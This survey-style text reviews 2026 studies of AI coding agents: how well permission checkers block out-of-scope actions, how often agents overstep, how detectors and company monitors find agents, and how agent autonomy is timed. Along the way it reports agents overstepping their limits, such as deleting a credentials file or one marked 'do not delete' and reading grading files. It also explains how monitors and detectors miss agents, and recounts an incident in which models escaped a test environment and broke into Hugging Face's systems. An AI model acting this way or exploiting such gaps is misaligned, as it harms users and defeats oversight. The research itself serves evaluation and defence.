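### Adding the missing rule

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues added a statement of scope to each request. In one cleanup task, the statement allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that were owned by "alex" and belonged to the "auth" component. It gave these conditions without listing the permitted objects. Each product's checker then judged the same recorded actions again.

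| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, with scope statement | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, with scope statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Claude Code starts at 67% here, and not at 54%, because the checker made its decisions afresh and approved 16 of the 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 13. In another repeat it approved 10. A single miss rate for Claude Code is therefore quite noisy, but a fall from 16 misses to 2 is much larger than that noise. (The paper's abstract presents the lower miss rates as results for the 132 actions with unstated rules, but the counts behind them cover all 143.)

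Both kinds of error became rarer. If the statements had only made the checkers more cautious, the checkers would have blocked more authorised actions too. The fall in false blocks was statistically clear for Claude Code and Qwen Code, and borderline for Codex, which made few false blocks to begin with.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, reports a similar effect on different material. Beno tested 23 models on synthetic tool calls and found that they caught between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points more of the violations when the boundaries of the 28 rules were written out as examples and counterexamples. Of these models, 21 also raised fewer false alarms. Beno works for a vendor of permission tools, which has an interest in such a result, but the result agrees with the finding of Yang and colleagues.

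Even with the rule in the request, checkers missed some actions, partly because they couldn't identify the target. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier query. In the common procedure, models that had the rule missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Across all kinds of action, the rule alone lowered the pooled miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%. Without the rule, the outputs didn't help. Claude Code withholds tool outputs from its checker for security reasons, so getting this improvement there would mean giving up some of that security.

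Codex missed some actions for a different reason. Its checker separately rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In the second run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating, so it had mostly applied the limit correctly. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of the 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in reach. These approvals reflect a policy about risk, so a better understanding of the user's request would not remove them. A company might reasonably want a checker to tolerate small oversteps.

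Finally, the three agents did all 128 tasks again with scope statements in the requests. In these 384 reruns, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the agent kept trying to write to memory files and left work unfinished.

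Zero in 384 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. But the reruns suggest that much of the benefit of a stated limit comes before the checker is involved, because the agent reads the request too. The reruns can't show how well the checkers would have performed, because the agents did nothing out of scope for them to catch.

### Reading a limit and inferring one

If a stated limit changes behaviour this much, a benchmark's designers have to decide whether to state it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice using agents with their permission prompts switched off. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four products tested deleted that file.

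Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user had consented to. When Claude Code ran on GLM-4.6, it took an out-of-scope action in 0.0% of the scenarios with the block and 17.1% of those without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the block and 15.8% without it.

When the prompt lists what the agent may delete, the agent can succeed by comparing each file with the list. A good score then shows that the agent can read a limit and keep to it. It provides little evidence that the agent would notice that an old-looking file might matter, which is what a user who leaves out the limit needs. A benchmark that stated the limits in every prompt would have the fault Messick called construct underrepresentation if its designers presented it as a measure of judgement. It could still be a good test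 for a company that writes its limits down.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues selected the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In their larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varies the wording, the files and the traps, Claude Code on GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of the scenarios with no information about scope and 11.8% of those with an explicit limit. That difference could easily be due to chance. Results on the smaller set were also unstable, with one model's rate without the consent block at 21.1% in one version and 6.6% in another.

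The 11.8% also shows that agents sometimes ignore a stated limit. In one run with an explicit limit, an agent deleted a file marked "do not delete". Yang and colleagues found no such behaviour in their reruns, but they used newer agents, and their statements covered every rule in the answer key. A hurried note from a real user would probably be less effective.

### Agents that guess

UnderSpecBench varies the vagueness of a request in a more controlled way. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with AmPermBench's, describe it in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote each of 69 operations tasks in 32 versions, which differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The files, tools and correct answer stay the same. The researchers ran all 2,208 prompts on five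 combinations of agent and model, with confirmation prompts turned off.

Among runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% crossed at least one boundary, depending on the combination, meaning that the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The range falls to 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, because the agents often stopped to ask a question or did nothing. The higher range measures how reliable the agents' actions were, and the lower one measures how often a request led to an overstep.

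Agents did worst when the target was vague. When they acted, they did exactly the right thing in 67.9% of runs if the request named a unique target, but in only 8.6% if it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents acted about as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

UnderSpecBench judges an action by its result, so its score partly reflects luck when several objects fit the request. For example, an agent that guesses the right branch scores a success, even though the user did not authorise that choice any more than a wrong one.

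An agent could ask the user instead of guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% or 45% of runs, depending on the software around it, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. But agents are more likely to ask about a missing target than about a missing limit. An agent that doesn't know which branch to delete can't continue and has an obvious question to ask, but it can finish the job without knowing about an access rule. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made parts of the instructions for 48 tasks vague or removed them. When the constraints were unclear, the share of tasks that agents finished fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs in which they followed the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would let them finish much of the incomplete work but would leave most of the violations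 in place.

### Rules that users write themselves

Another remedy is to have users set the limits before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional background in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

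One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved 8 actions automatically and passed the other 10, including all 7 oversteps, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it.

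The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of oversteps, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything and 54% in the group with the model. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed everything and 14.5 points lower than in the group with the model. Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

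Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the oversteps, and they usually said yes. The assistant carried out 148 oversteps in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

The study had no real money or data at stake, and Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was similar among participants recruited before then. Its four categories were also much broader than the scope statements of Yang and colleagues. A rule about deleting things applies equally to a duplicate itinerary and an old timesheet. We therefore can't infer from the study how well a developer could describe the limits of a single task. The results suggest that many people who are offered a chance to settle the limits beforehand will put off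 the decision.

### Who decides what is out of scope

One of Yan's seven oversteps was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call counted as going beyond the task because nobody had asked for it, but between 84% and 100% of the participants who saw the prompt approved it, depending on the group. Yan distinguishes between what the task authorised and what the person wanted, and the label "overstep" is correct by the first standard. But it is probably wrong if a permission checker is meant to stop actions that users would object to.

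AmPermBench is open to a similar objection. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were specified only in the answer key, so the checker could not have found them in the request or the tool outputs. Some of the "misses" may therefore be faults in the labels, and the rates of 54% to 93% may partly reflect differences between the answer key and what the user wrote.

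Other benchmarks have related problems. Two people reviewed 50 of the runs in Qu and colleagues' study and upheld 19 of the 25 that the automatic scoring had flagged. AM-Bench scores agents against constraints that the agents aren't shown. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any call that the task doesn't need as excessive, even a harmless check of an account balance. The benchmark that supplied the tasks confirms only 27.0% of the paper's labels, and the rest come from the paper's own rules. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 54% of the excessive calls it judged, or 30% with the harmful ones weighted more heavily.

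The reply to the objection is that unstated limits can be real. Someone who asks an assistant to clear the old files out of a shared folder rarely means a colleague's files too, and may not think it needs saying. If a human assistant deleted them, few people would accept the literal wording of the request as an excuse. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests such expectations in 205 scenarios, and the best of 16 models passed 48.3%. However, agents in those scenarios could discover the relevant constraint by exploring the environment. In AmPermBench, an agent could often discover that an artifact belonged to a colleague, but not that the task excluded it.

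The reply is more convincing for some rules than for others. The ownership rule is easy to defend. Most people would assume it, and a colleague's claim to the files doesn't depend on what the user meant, since the user may have no right to authorise deleting them. A rule that limits the cleanup to one software component is much harder to defend. Nothing in a request about stale artifacts for certain tickets suggests that limit, and even a careful human would probably miss it. A miss rate for ownership violations alone would be better evidence about a checker's judgement than a rate that combines them with other violations.

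Anthropic instructs its checker to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The checker should block this, because the job could belong to someone else. By that standard, it should also have blocked the deletion of the colleague's artifacts, regardless of the answer key. But in many of AmPermBench's authorised actions, the agent also chose the targets itself and happened to choose ones the key allows. A checker that applied the instruction strictly would have few misses but a great many false blocks. Asking the user would often be the right response, but miss rates and false-block rates count only approvals and blocks.

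The scope-statement experiment settles part of this dispute by showing that the checkers' earlier misses did not come mainly from an inability to follow rules. Given a clear limit, the checkers could apply it to most of the actions they had previously approved. The experiment can't show that the labels were right, because Yang and colleagues took the statements from the same answer key. If the key had arbitrarily allowed only even-numbered artifacts, stating that rule would probably have improved the scores too. The statements were also complete and correct, and nobody has tested how the checkers respond to partial or mistaken ones.

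The original requests did contain some clues about which actions were authorised. In the best of the common set-ups, a model with no scope statement blocked 71% of the out-of-scope actions and 30% of the authorised ones, so it must have had some evidence to use, perhaps how broad a command was or how it chose its targets. The checkers in the three products made little or no use of such clues, so the labels do not explain every miss.

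Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate also state how they decided which actions were out of scope, which limits the requests contained, and what information the checker could see. Claude Code's miss rate on the same 24 actions fell from 67% to 8% when only the limits in the requests changed.

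## Detecting AI agents on workplace computers and in AI companies' own traffic

A permission checker can only check agents that somebody has connected to it, and many companies don't know which agents their employees are running. A developer can install a coding agent without asking the IT department, or write one in a few dozen lines of Python. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, an open-source program for finding such agents on Windows laptops.

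Agent Detector scans a laptop two minutes after each logon and then once an hour. It uses information that Windows already keeps, such as running programs, open network connections and installed software. It doesn't read prompts or conversations, and it doesn't block anything. If it finds an unapproved agent, the user must acknowledge a notice.

### A three-part definition and a narrower rule

Canale and Soulis define an agent by three properties, but a list of processes and connections doesn't show all three. The detector therefore labels a program a "probable agent" if it is communicating with a model and has started a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a script interpreter.

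| Part of the definition | What the rule requires | Effect of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software reaches a language model, over the internet or on the same machine | A current connection to a model service that the detector can identify | Misses agents that use an unlisted service or have no connection open during the scan |
| It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions | Nothing | Programs without a loop can match |
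| It has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, files, a browser or network services | A shell or interpreter that the program started, directly or through one other process | Misses agents whose tools run inside their own process |

An agent can edit files or send web requests with its own code, without starting a shell, or it can control a browser directly. The rule misses such agents even though they fully meet the definition. Claude Code's auto mode skips certain file edits by design, but the detector misses these actions because they leave no separate process for it to find.

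The detector can also overcount agents because it doesn't test for a loop. A simple script that asks a model to write a commit message and then runs Git could match, since the detector includes Git among the shells it looks for. This would be construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense.

Whatever the rule, monitoring a laptop's own process list misses some agents. Programs inside a virtual machine or a container don't appear in that list, and neither do agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud.

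Agent Detector also uses other evidence, including a catalogue of 39 known tools and 184 entries for model services. On the first author's computer, Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including an editor extension, configuration folders and a history folder. A home-made Python agent left only two kinds, a connection and a shell. The narrow rule therefore matters most for agents that employees write themselves, which an inventory of installed software would not list either.

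### A test with 12 synthetic agents

To test the detector, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most keep a connection open to a real model service and send harmless commands to a shell, but they use an invalid key, so no model ever answers. The test also included 3 AI components, which are AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as a script that queries a model but has no tools. The other 9 programs did harmless tasks, such as installing a package or building a program. Each of the 24 programs ran for about half a minute, and the researchers repeated the whole set five times with ordinary user rights.

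They compared the detector with a list of known program names and with two behavioural rules. The wider rule flags any program that has a secure web connection and has started a shell. The narrower rule flags only interpreters, such as Python, that meet both conditions. The table counts what each method flagged in at least three of the five runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
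| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Agent Detector's perfect score depends partly on what counts as a detection. Canale and Soulis accepted any finding of at least medium confidence, including one that only reports a connection to a known model service. The script without tools produced the same finding, so that finding can't show that a program acts on anything. The model-plus-shell rule found 10 of the 12 agents. It missed one that drives a browser and starts no shell, and another that starts shells lasting only a moment. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their criterion is generous and list the findings for each agent so that readers can apply a stricter one.

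Canale and Soulis also fixed two faults that the test exposed, then ran it again. An early version of the detector had flagged one of the harmless workloads, and a later one had missed four agents whose providers share network addresses with other websites. The new results for those five programs therefore don't show how the detector handles unfamiliar cases. Even taken at face value, a result of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

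None of this measures the rule's coverage in a real company, because the researchers chose the 12 agents and gave most of them a permanently open shell. They note that nobody has yet measured how often real agents have a shell and an identifiable connection open.

### Behavioural twins

Three of the four harmless workloads that the behavioural rules flagged were what Canale and Soulis call behavioural twins, programs that behave exactly like an agent but talk to a different kind of service. The researchers made them by pointing three of their agent scripts at ordinary services, such as an index of Python packages, instead of a model. The processes, connections and timing stayed the same.

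A detector that uses only behaviour must classify an agent and its twin the same way, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the twin, however well its designers tune it. The problem also occurs with programs that weren't built as twins. The fourth false alarm came from an ordinary package installation, which often involves downloading files over a secure connection while running commands in a shell.

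This is why a wider behavioural rule brings more false alarms. Dropping the requirement for an interpreter caught one more agent in the test, but the rule still missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser. On the first author's computer, the wider rule also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer, which both hold web connections and start shells. Dropping the shell requirement as well would flag almost every program that uses the web. The computer had about 350 processes running, so a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise three or four false alarms per scan.

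Canale and Soulis point out that the argument has a limit, because real agents and automation scripts rarely behave exactly alike. A better behavioural rule might tell them apart by the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, or by how soon a command follows it. They tested only simple rules about processes and connections.

Agent Detector distinguishes twins by the identity of the service, which introduces a new boundary: a catalogue that somebody has to keep up to date. In a separate robustness test, it missed an agent that reached its model through an intermediary the catalogue didn't list, though both behavioural rules flagged the agent. Accepting some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms seems reasonable for a tool that interrupts people with a notice they must acknowledge, but it would be less reasonable if a company used the same scans to estimate how many agents it has.

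### Agents that are visible only part of the time

An hourly scan can also miss an agent that starts and exits between scans. The detector missed one test agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. With administrator rights, a scan could still find a record that Python had run, but that record would not show whether an agent had run.

Canale and Soulis also built an intermittent agent, which called a model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call and started one brief shell per call. They scanned it 40 times at random moments. The detector reported it in 15 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). In all 15, the evidence was the agent's connection to Anthropic's service, which shows only that a program is using a model. The model-plus-shell rule, which identifies a probable agent, fired in only 4 scans (10%), because the connection and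 the shell had to be open at the same instant.

This matters less for finding out whether a laptop has such an agent than for measuring how much people use agents. Suppose the agent works all day, and each of eight hourly scans independently has the same 15 in 40 chance of reporting it. At least one scan will then report it about 98% of the time. If the agent works for only 20 minutes, an hourly scan has a one in three chance of falling within that period and about a one in eight chance of reporting the agent, so counting the scans that found something would greatly understate how much agents are used. The scans might not be independent either. In the main test, the scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules, and the detector missed this agent in all five runs with administrator rights because the two schedules were out of step.

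The detector can also miss agents that stay connected. Windows lists the numerical address at the other end of a connection but not the name of the service. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the address alone is weak evidence of which service is in use. The detector gets the name from the computer's record of recent lookups, but entries in that record expire. Canale and Soulis kept 12 agents connected to four such providers for six minutes. The detector could identify the service in 168 of 288 scans, and in none after 295 seconds. It could identify OpenAI's service for at most 55 seconds. If an agent holds one connection open for an hour, the detector can therefore identify it for at most about five minutes, unless another program looks up the same name.

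Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its service, so these scans can identify a connection to it for as long as the connection lasts. They therefore miss fewer home-made agents running on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. A company that used the scans to compare providers would find more agents on Anthropic's models even if employees used both equally.

The main test avoided most of these difficulties because every scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. Canale and Soulis call this the best case for a periodic scan. They propose a trial on a real group of employees, with the notice switched off, to measure how common unapproved agents are and how often the detector is wrong.

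### Tracing at system level

Continuous recording removes the gaps between scans. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its network traffic and system calls. System calls are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to another computer. The recording includes every process the agent starts.

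The system record covers much more than the agent's own log, in which the smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a script, its log contains the command but not the files that the script opened. In one example, an agent checks a list of academic citations for fakes. Its log shows one piece of code looking up titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system record shows that this code connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

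Bühler and colleagues ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and examined the tasks on which all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. In 18% of these cases the agent also did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. The tests could not reveal either behavior because they cover only the result.

System-level tracing also has boundaries. Recording starts after the last preparation step and stops before the first step that collects results, so it misses anything that happens during set-up. The researchers also leave out frequent calls that don't name a file, host or program. Most of these act on a file that is already open, so the record shows that the agent opened a file for writing but not each change it made. The record is also limited to the agent's user account and the processes descending from the agent. If the agent asked a service already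 running under another account to delete something, the record would not include the deletion itself.

Bühler and colleagues describe these exclusions openly and claim completeness only at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. The exclusions are sensible for studying how an agent works, but AgentSpy has to start the agent itself, so it can't find agents that a company doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis suggest that ordinary security logging, which records each new process and connection as it appears, would catch short-lived agents on employees' laptops. They did not test this approach, and it would produce far more data.

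### Traces in code repositories

Some researchers look for traces that agents leave in their work. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for signs of coding agents. These signs include commits (saved sets of changes) that name an agent as co-author, pull requests (proposed changes) from an agent's account, and files such as CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for Claude Code. In February 2026 the researchers estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), gives 15 to 19% for mid-October 2025.

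Earlier AI assistants, which complete lines of code inside an editor, leave no explicit trace in a repository. Agents often leave marks in commits and files in the project, but users can switch off the marks and tell Git to keep the files out of the shared project. An agent may also leave no trace if it only answers questions about the code, or if its user copies its work and commits it by hand.

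In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), the same team applied its method to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and estimated adoption at 71.83% to 76.15%. When the team rechecked the older projects in April, the estimate was 26.46% to 32.89%. Of the newer projects, 11.81% contained no agent files but named some in their ignore lists, which tell Git what to leave out. About 23% of the newer projects that did contain agent files had no commits the team could attribute to an agent. Robbes and colleagues see strong signs that their method misses some agent use.

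The upper estimate is an attempt to correct for low coverage. Of the 7,680 newer projects with agent files or ignore-list entries, 73.23% also had commits marked as an agent's work. Another 1,510 projects had marked commits but no sign of agent files. If commit marks reveal 73.23% of the users in that group as well, its true size is about 2,062:

1,510 / 0.7323 ≈ 2,062

Adding the 7,680 gives 9,742 projects, or 76.15%. This assumes that projects without agent files have marked commits as often as projects with them. That is doubtful, because someone who keeps an agent's files out of a project may also switch off the agent's commit marks, which would make even the upper estimate too low.

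The sample also has a boundary, since it includes only public projects with at least 10 stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. AI tools are also heavily overrepresented among the newer projects, and their developers are probably keener on agents than most. A project counts as an adopter if it has even a single trace of agent use, so the percentages don't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

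### What AI companies disclose about monitoring their own agents

AI companies know that agents write code, run experiments and test other models on their systems, but it is unclear how much of this activity anyone reviews. In offline monitoring, a second model reads records of what an agent has done and flags anything suspicious for human reviewers. A permission checker instead decides whether to allow an action before the agent takes it.

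According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are made-up records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. Comparing the monitor with a second method is the right idea, but employees may notice only the obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from this how effective the monitoring is overall.

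Coverage is a separate question. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, write that developers do not currently disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. They also cite a statement by OpenAI that its monitoring leaves less than 0.1% of traffic uncovered. These two claims are compatible if the 0.1% applies to one category of activity. The statement comes from an OpenAI page about monitoring internal coding agents, and Charnock and colleagues use it to illustrate how high coverage in one category can leave important gaps elsewhere. (Five of the paper's eight authors are at GovAI, so the two publications are not fully independent assessments of what companies disclose.)

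Their example of such a gap is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on those tests. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

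In March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found gaps in it. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring did not cover agent traffic from outside Claude Code and missed all calls by subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands part of its task. They do not say how much activity went uncounted.

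### Shares of traffic and shares of consequential activity

OpenAI's 0.1% is the uncovered share of traffic, and the uncovered share of the activity that matters could be quite different. The hypothetical checker, for example, screened 95% of an agent's actions but only 60% of the out-of-scope ones.

Let u be the share of all traffic that is uncovered and p the share of all traffic that is consequential, such as actions that affect production systems or the files containing a model's parameters. At worst, all the uncovered traffic is consequential, which gives

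largest possible uncovered share of consequential activity = u / p, or 100% if p is smaller than u

With u at 0.1%, the result depends heavily on p. If 1% of traffic is consequential, the monitoring misses at most a tenth of that consequential traffic. If only 0.05% is consequential, the monitoring could miss all of it and the company's figure would still be correct. The figure also depends on whether the company counts traffic in sessions, tool calls or units of text, because one long session can contain thousands of calls.

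The worst case is unlikely, but there is no reason to expect the traffic that monitoring misses to resemble the rest. The gaps tend to fall on particular kinds of activity, such as cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and subagents at Anthropic. Cybersecurity tests are probably a small part of a company's traffic, but a model is most likely to attempt an attack during them.

A low coverage figure can also understate how well a company is protected. A company that monitored only a fifth of its traffic could be better protected than one that monitored 99%, if that fifth contained everything that could do serious damage. Running the most capable monitors on everything is very expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and save the stronger ones for riskier activity. Traffic checked by either kind counts as "covered", so the word can describe very different levels of scrutiny.

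Incomplete records reduce coverage further. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some environments had reset and some runs had ended early.

GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction they monitor for each type of deployment. Separate figures would have shown whether cybersecurity tests were covered, which a single company-wide percentage can hide. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, to check how much consequential traffic is monitored, including evaluation runs, subagent calls and work on production systems. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting such evaluators in.

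## Measuring an agent's independent work by the length of a turn

Besides counting agents and their actions, a company can time how long an agent works without human involvement. Anthropic did this for Claude Code in its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*.

### When the clock starts and stops

The study's unit is the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks the user a question or stops because the user interrupts. Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix at 2:00, Claude finishes at 2:03 and the developer replies at 2:20. The turn lasted three minutes, and the next 17 minutes are not part of any turn.

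Anthropic could measure turn length directly because Claude Code is its own product and it can follow a session from start to finish. It calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Harder tasks make turns longer, but a faster model or several subagents working at once will finish the same job in a shorter turn. Asking the user a question also ends a turn, so an agent that guesses will tend to have longer turns than one that asks. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

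The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic focuses on these extreme turns because it thinks they reveal the most about ambitious uses. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it harder tasks. That is plausible, but an extreme percentile also depends heavily on who is using the product. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If new users each took as many turns as existing users, and none of those turns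 were long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then fall even if nobody changed how they worked. Anthropic gives the larger user base as one likely reason for the decline, along with people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Anthropic said it planned to extend the analysis over time. Its June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April but gives no new turn lengths. Instead, it reports an average of about ten actions per prompt, with about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice and about 12 where the user seemed to be an expert. A typical session had about four turns, so a turn beyond the 99.9th percentile would occur roughly once in 250 sessions.

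### One afternoon counted three ways

A hypothetical developer keeps one Claude Code session open from 1:00 to 5:00. She makes four small requests, which take Claude a minute each, and one large request, which takes 30 minutes. During the large one, Claude starts three subagents that work in parallel for 20 minutes each. She also sends a second session into the background, where it works on a single prompt for two hours. Meanwhile, a scheduled script runs Claude Code for an hour with no one present.

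| Activity | By turn | By session | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four small requests | 4 turns of 1 minute | 1 session, open for 240 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One large request | 1 turn of 30 minutes | Same session | 30 minutes |
| Three subagents | No turns of their own | Same session | 60 minutes |
| Background session | 1 turn of 120 minutes, if it counts as interactive | 1 session of 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
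| Scheduled script | Not counted | 1 session of 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 5 or 6 turns | 3 sessions, 420 minutes | 274 minutes |

The median turn is one minute whether or not the background session counts, but the longest is either 30 minutes or two hours. Without the background session, the turns add up to 34 minutes, about 12% of the total running time. With it, they add up to 154 minutes, or 56%. Counting by session has the opposite fault, because the main session was open for four hours and idle for nearly three and a half of them. The running time is longer than the afternoon itself because several agents worked at once. (It includes 20 minutes in which the main agent may only have been waiting for its subagents.)

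The script is missing from the turn column because both of Anthropic's studies cover only interactive sessions. In June, Anthropic called the non-interactive use it had left out "a substantial share of activity". It is unclear whether Anthropic would class a background session as interactive. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes one as a full conversation that keeps running without a terminal attached. The two studies don't resolve this because they cover months before May, when agent view, the screen for managing such sessions, came out as a research preview (Anthropic, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026).

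Companies can record more of the afternoon than the turn series does. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to the usage data that Claude Code can export, lists a separate record for most of these activities:

- Each prompt has a record of the turn's total duration, and another record gives the time spent waiting for permission decisions.
- Each subagent has its own identifier inside the turn that started it, so a company can add up the subagents' work.
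- A session counter goes up at every start, including when a user resumes an old conversation or opens the agent view screen.
- An active-time counter leaves out idle time and separates the user's activity from the agent's. Its description leaves open whether two subagents working at once for a minute add one minute or two.

In the February post, Anthropic does not say whether its turn lengths include time spent waiting for permission. Manual approval was the default during the study, but the default is now auto mode, which removes most of the prompts. If the old figures include the waits, the same work would produce shorter turns today, so later figures would not be directly comparable.

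By early 2026, some heavy users commonly ran agents in parallel. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven staff members produced in January. While at least one agent was active, the average number running ranged from 1.07 to 2.74 across the seven people. The person with the highest average sometimes left agents alone for one to three hours or more while starting other sessions. That person also used a loop that repeatedly feeds an agent the same instructions, and METR notes that such an agent may keep running without doing real work. Total running time can therefore overstate independent work, even though it covers the most activity.

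### Turns in other data

Other researchers have also timed coding agents, but not all of them define a turn the same way. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. They timed each turn from the user's message to the agent's last output before the next request, a method detailed in the University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*. The median was 38 seconds, close to Anthropic's, but the 99th percentile was 43.9 minutes, so turns that long were about ten times as common as in Anthropic's data. The developers were recording their own research work, and they probably gave agents longer tasks than most people do.

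The same data confirm that session length is a poor substitute. The average session was open for 8.2 hours, and the agent spent 92.3% of that time waiting for a person. The median session lasted 5.1 minutes, so a few sessions that stayed open for days account for much of the average.

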